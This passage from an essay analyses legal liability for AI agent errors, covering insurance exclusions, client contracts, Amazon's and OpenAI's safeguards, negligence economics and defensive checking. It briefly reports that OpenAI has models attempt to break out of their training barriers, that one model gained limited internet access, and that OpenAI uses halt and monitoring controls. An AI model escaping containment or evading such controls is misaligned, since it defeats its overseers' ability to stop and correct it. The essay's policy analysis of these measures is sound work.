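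It isn't clear how many insurers use these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July how many had adopted them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market in which most insurers' wording still did not mention AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were becoming more common in both general liability and errors and omissions policies.

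Insurers have a sensible reason to worry that one AI error could lead to many claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims. Forty copies of an agent working on 40 databases could likewise repeat the same error in each one. There are also too few past claims to show how often this will happen.

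But an insurance exclusion is a crude way to encourage care, because it treats careful and careless firms alike. A wealthy utility may become more careful once it has to pay for floods itself. A small contractor that could never pay for one has less to lose, and no longer has an insurer asking how it uses agents. A lower premium for contractors who keep backups out of an agent's reach would work better.

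There are some signs of a market for AI cover. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that Armilla, a start-up insurer, has introduced specific AI cover with Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may charge extra for AI risk instead of excluding it. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Doyle has a commercial reason to prefer narrower exclusions, but the flood example suggests his warning is fair.

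### Client contracts and the ACEC study

Clients can require more than negligence law does. A utility that hires a contractor to migrate its alarms could insist on a rehearsal and on keeping the old server in control until somebody has compared every threshold. Such a contract would bind even programmers who are outside any licensing board's authority.

The best evidence on what clients are doing is the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), an August study of American engineering firms. The institute belongs to the American Council of Engineering Companies, a trade association. The institute reviewed the literature, sorted the risks of AI into eight areas, and then interviewed 21 people from six groups: leaders of engineering firms, public owners of infrastructure, technology vendors, AI consultants, insurance and legal specialists, and licensing authorities.

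Interviewees in every group said that engineers remain responsible for work that AI helped to produce. The legal and insurance specialists thought that liability comes more from relying on AI output without proper review than from the AI's mistakes. Licensing officials wanted engineers to take an active part throughout the work. Interviewees generally wanted firms to document the reasons for engineering decisions, but did not think firms had to keep every exchange with an AI.

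Most clients in the study took little interest in the technology. One public owner said, "I don't really care whether you use AI", and wanted only to know that the answer was right. But a couple of interviewees had seen infrastructure owners add AI terms to engineering contracts, including terms on acceptable uses, disclosure, approval and limits on sensitive projects.

The study shows what experienced people worry about, but not how common their views are. Its 21 interviews were split among six groups, and the institute chose the participants deliberately and warns against treating their agreement as a statistic. Few executives would tell an interviewer that their firm avoids responsibility. The study also did not measure whether firms had started to check AI work more carefully. It advises firms to take steps such as naming the work that always needs professional review and checking whether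 their insurance still covers them, but it does not record whether they do so.

A contract also depends on the client knowing what to ask for. A clause that requires "human review of all AI output" may only lead reviewers to approve the output in a hurry. The neighbours, who did not sign the contract, usually could not enforce even a good clause.

### Employers' rules at Amazon and OpenAI

An employer can change practice faster than a court can, because a manager can revoke an agent's access in an afternoon. The most widely reported example is a supposed rule at Amazon that the company denies exists.

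Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in March 2026. One lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quoted an internal note whose list of causes included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

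Amazon gave Fortune (2026) a different account. It said only one of the incidents was related to AI, none involved AI-written code, and junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Both accounts might be partly true if some teams planned such a rule but the company never adopted it generally, though there is no public evidence of that. Amazon's supposed rule is therefore poor evidence that large companies have begun to require sign-off. The internal note is better evidence that some people at Amazon thought its safeguards had not kept up with its use of AI.

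Even a real sign-off rule might not achieve much if a senior engineer has to approve every AI-assisted change from a large team. The engineer may start approving changes as routinely as Anthropic's testers clicked through permission prompts. A rule that covered only changes to checkout and payments would give the engineer more time to review each one.

OpenAI's changes are better documented. The company set them out on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the main ones:

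- OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, and has teams of models try to break out so that it can find weaknesses in the barriers.
- A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If that system fails, output from the most capable research models stops as well.
- Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use them outside research, and another before public release.

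These measures closely match the duties to limit access, be able to stop an agent and place gates before serious steps. Stopping the output when the control system fails is particularly sensible, because an accident may disable that system just when somebody needs it. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access, and it held back some releases to meet its safety standards.

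In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. It described full safety cases, the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear firms make, as something to work towards.

OpenAI's rules govern its own research and releases, so they don't stop a customer from giving an agent the password to an alarm database. The company made these changes after its own agents caused trouble, without a court order. So far, accidents seem to have done more than legal liability to change employers' rules.

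### Licensing boards

North Carolina's board has already changed what its licensees must be able to prove when they seal AI-assisted work. Other boards could adopt similar rules, and could suspend an engineer who sealed an agent's drawings without taking part in the design. Other engineers would probably learn more from a published order describing that engineer's mistake than from another statement that they remain responsible. This is untested, because no board appears to have published such an order.

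### Why careful use can still cause more harm

The nine duties concern how carefully someone uses an agent for a particular job. They put no limit on how many jobs agents do.

The economist Steven Shavell explained why this matters in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The total harm from an activity depends on how carefully people do it and on how much of it they do.
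2. Under negligence law, people who take reasonable care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen.
3. They therefore have no financial reason to count those accidents when deciding whether to do more of the activity.
4. So they tend to do too much of any activity that remains dangerous to others even when they do it carefully.

Strict liability would make people pay for every accident they caused, which would give them a reason to consider the risk that remains after they take reasonable care. In theory, a court applying negligence law could ask whether someone did an activity too often. But it would need to know what each extra job was worth to that person, and courts rarely have that information.

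The earlier figures for database migrations show how the total can grow. An unreviewed migration had an expected loss of $800, and a review that caught 90% of errors cut that to $80. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole loss falls on neighbours and that a contractor takes on far more work once agents make it cheap.

| | Migrations a year | Expected harm from each | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
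| Few migrations, no review | 50 | $800 | $40,000 |
| Many migrations, all reviewed | 1,000 | $80 | $80,000 |

Each migration is ten times safer, but there are twenty times as many, so the expected harm doubles. Because the contractor has taken reasonable care every time, it owes the neighbours nothing for that harm.

The added harm may be acceptable, because the extra migrations may be worth far more than $80 each. But the contractor also has reason to go ahead with migrations worth less than that. If a migration earns the contractor only $50 after paying for the review and the neighbours lose $80 on average, together they are $30 worse off on average.

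One objection is that agents will often replace people who make more mistakes, and in those cases giving agents more work would reduce harm. That is a good reason not to limit agents in general, but it doesn't apply to work that nobody would have done without agents. Another objection is that negligence law can treat the decision to use an agent as careless in itself, as section 307 of the Restatement of Torts does for unfit tools. This would rule out using agents for some jobs, but a court is unlikely to decide that a contractor should have stopped after 800 successful migrations.

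Liability insurance wouldn't solve the problem either, because an insurer has little reason to charge for accidents that its customer doesn't have to pay for. Strict liability for users would solve it, but it would also make the utility pay in the version of the story where the utility was careful and the jury found no fault. Lawmakers might reasonably reserve strict liability for the most dangerous uses of agents.

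### People with little reason to comply

Even where the law requires a precaution, skipping it may be cheaper. The $300 review is worth buying for a contractor who would otherwise expect to pay $800 in damages per migration. But if victims can trace only one error in three, the expected damages fall to about $267, and a contractor who cares only about money will skip the review. Errors can be hard to trace because a wrong threshold might sit in a database for years before a pump fails, and by then the agent's log may be gone.

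The threat of a lawsuit is also too weak when a defendant can't pay for the harm. A freelancer with $50,000 can't lose more than that, even if a mistake causes $400,000 in damage. If one unreviewed migration in 500 goes wrong, the freelancer expects to lose at most $100 per job, so the threat of a lawsuit does not justify a $300 review. Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Requiring contractors to carry insurance is a common answer, but it fails if the policy excludes AI.

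No licensing board has authority over most programmers. Those who work for a company seldom pay damages themselves, so their employer's rules probably matter most to them. A programmer who publishes a free tool in their spare time may have no employer, client or insurer to set any rules.

Competition can weaken the duties too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, saw no need to pause training in August when OpenAI paused some of its own. A company that spends a fifth more on computing because of monitoring has to recover that money. In engineering, the ACEC Research Institute warns that financial pressure may lead firms to put efficiency ahead of oversight, but many of its interviewees thought that failing to adapt might be the greater long-term risk.

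A shared standard should help careful firms, since every competitor would be required to do the same checks. It will help much less if clients can't see whether a supplier did them. For example, two bids for the same migration look alike on paper even if only one includes a rehearsal, and that one will usually cost more.

### The risk of defensive checking

Some firms may instead check far too much. Critics have long accused doctors of a similar practice called defensive medicine, which means ordering tests and treatments mainly to avoid being sued. Economists have tried to measure it by studying what happens when the threat of lawsuits changes.

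In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Some states limited doctors' liability in that period, for instance by capping damages. These limits reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications, which suggests that some of the earlier treatment had done patients little good.

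Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found something similar in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Active-duty American service members could not sue over their treatment at military hospitals, while family members treated there could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, without measurable harm to patients.

Other results are less clear. Ali Moghtaderi, Steven Farmer and Bernard Black, in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (2019), examined damage caps that states adopted in the 2000s. Rates of the main imaging tests rose after the caps, although they should have fallen if doctors had been ordering scans out of fear of lawsuits. Together, the studies suggest that doctors provide a modest amount of defensive treatment in some settings, but they don't show that fear of lawsuits explains most medical spending.

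The comparison with agents is imperfect because somebody else usually pays for a doctor's extra scan, and the doctor may even earn money from it, while a utility pays for its own reviews and so has a good reason not to order useless ones. The comparison fits better inside the utility, where a manager who fears blame can demand ten approvals and leave the engineers to do the work. It also fits a contractor who bills for reviews by the hour. The medical studies also looked mainly at how much liability doctors faced, whereas the proposed standard would change how clearly people know their duties.

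Too many approval gates may do more harm than too many scans. Anthropic's testers became less likely to stop a dangerous command as they received more approval requests, so a manager who adds gates out of caution could make the alarm database less safe.

Excessive paperwork is another risk, since a firm worried about lawsuits might keep every prompt and write a long justification for each small job. The ACEC interviewees' advice to record the reasons for important decisions seems better, and software can keep an agent's log automatically. A useful record for the alarm migration might be one page explaining what could go wrong, how the engineer compared the thresholds and who approved the switch.

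### Why clear duties could encourage deployment

A vague standard can cause overchecking by itself. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that people who don't know exactly what a court will require may take more care than the law intends, because a little extra care makes a finding of negligence less likely.

Suppose a flood would cost $2 million. After the 90% review, one migration in 5,000 still goes wrong, so the expected loss is $400. A second review costs $300 and would catch half the remaining errors, which saves only $200, so the Hand formula does not require it. But if the utility thinks there is an 80% chance that a jury would call the omission careless, it expects to pay $320 in damages without the second review and nothing with it. It will buy a review that isn't worth its cost, or decide not to use the agent. A clear rule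 that one well-tested review is enough would remove that problem.

Uncertainty about liability can also make contractors less careful. A contractor who thinks a jury will probably excuse an unreviewed migration may skip even the first review. A clear duty would help here too, by making the result of a lawsuit easier to predict.

Engineers also face some legal pressure to use agents. The UK taskforce has warned professionals who fail to use AI, and some ACEC interviewees expected firms to be asked why they had not used an AI-assisted review. An engineer who faces criticism both for using agents and for not using them needs to know what proper supervision involves.

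Clear duties would plausibly make cautious utilities more willing to use agents and make careless ones slow down. Frakes's results on national medical standards fit this, since narrowing the gap between places can mean more treatment in some and less in others. But nobody appears to have shown this effect for agents. People may also do only what a clear list requires, which would be a poor result if the list isn't updated as agents change.
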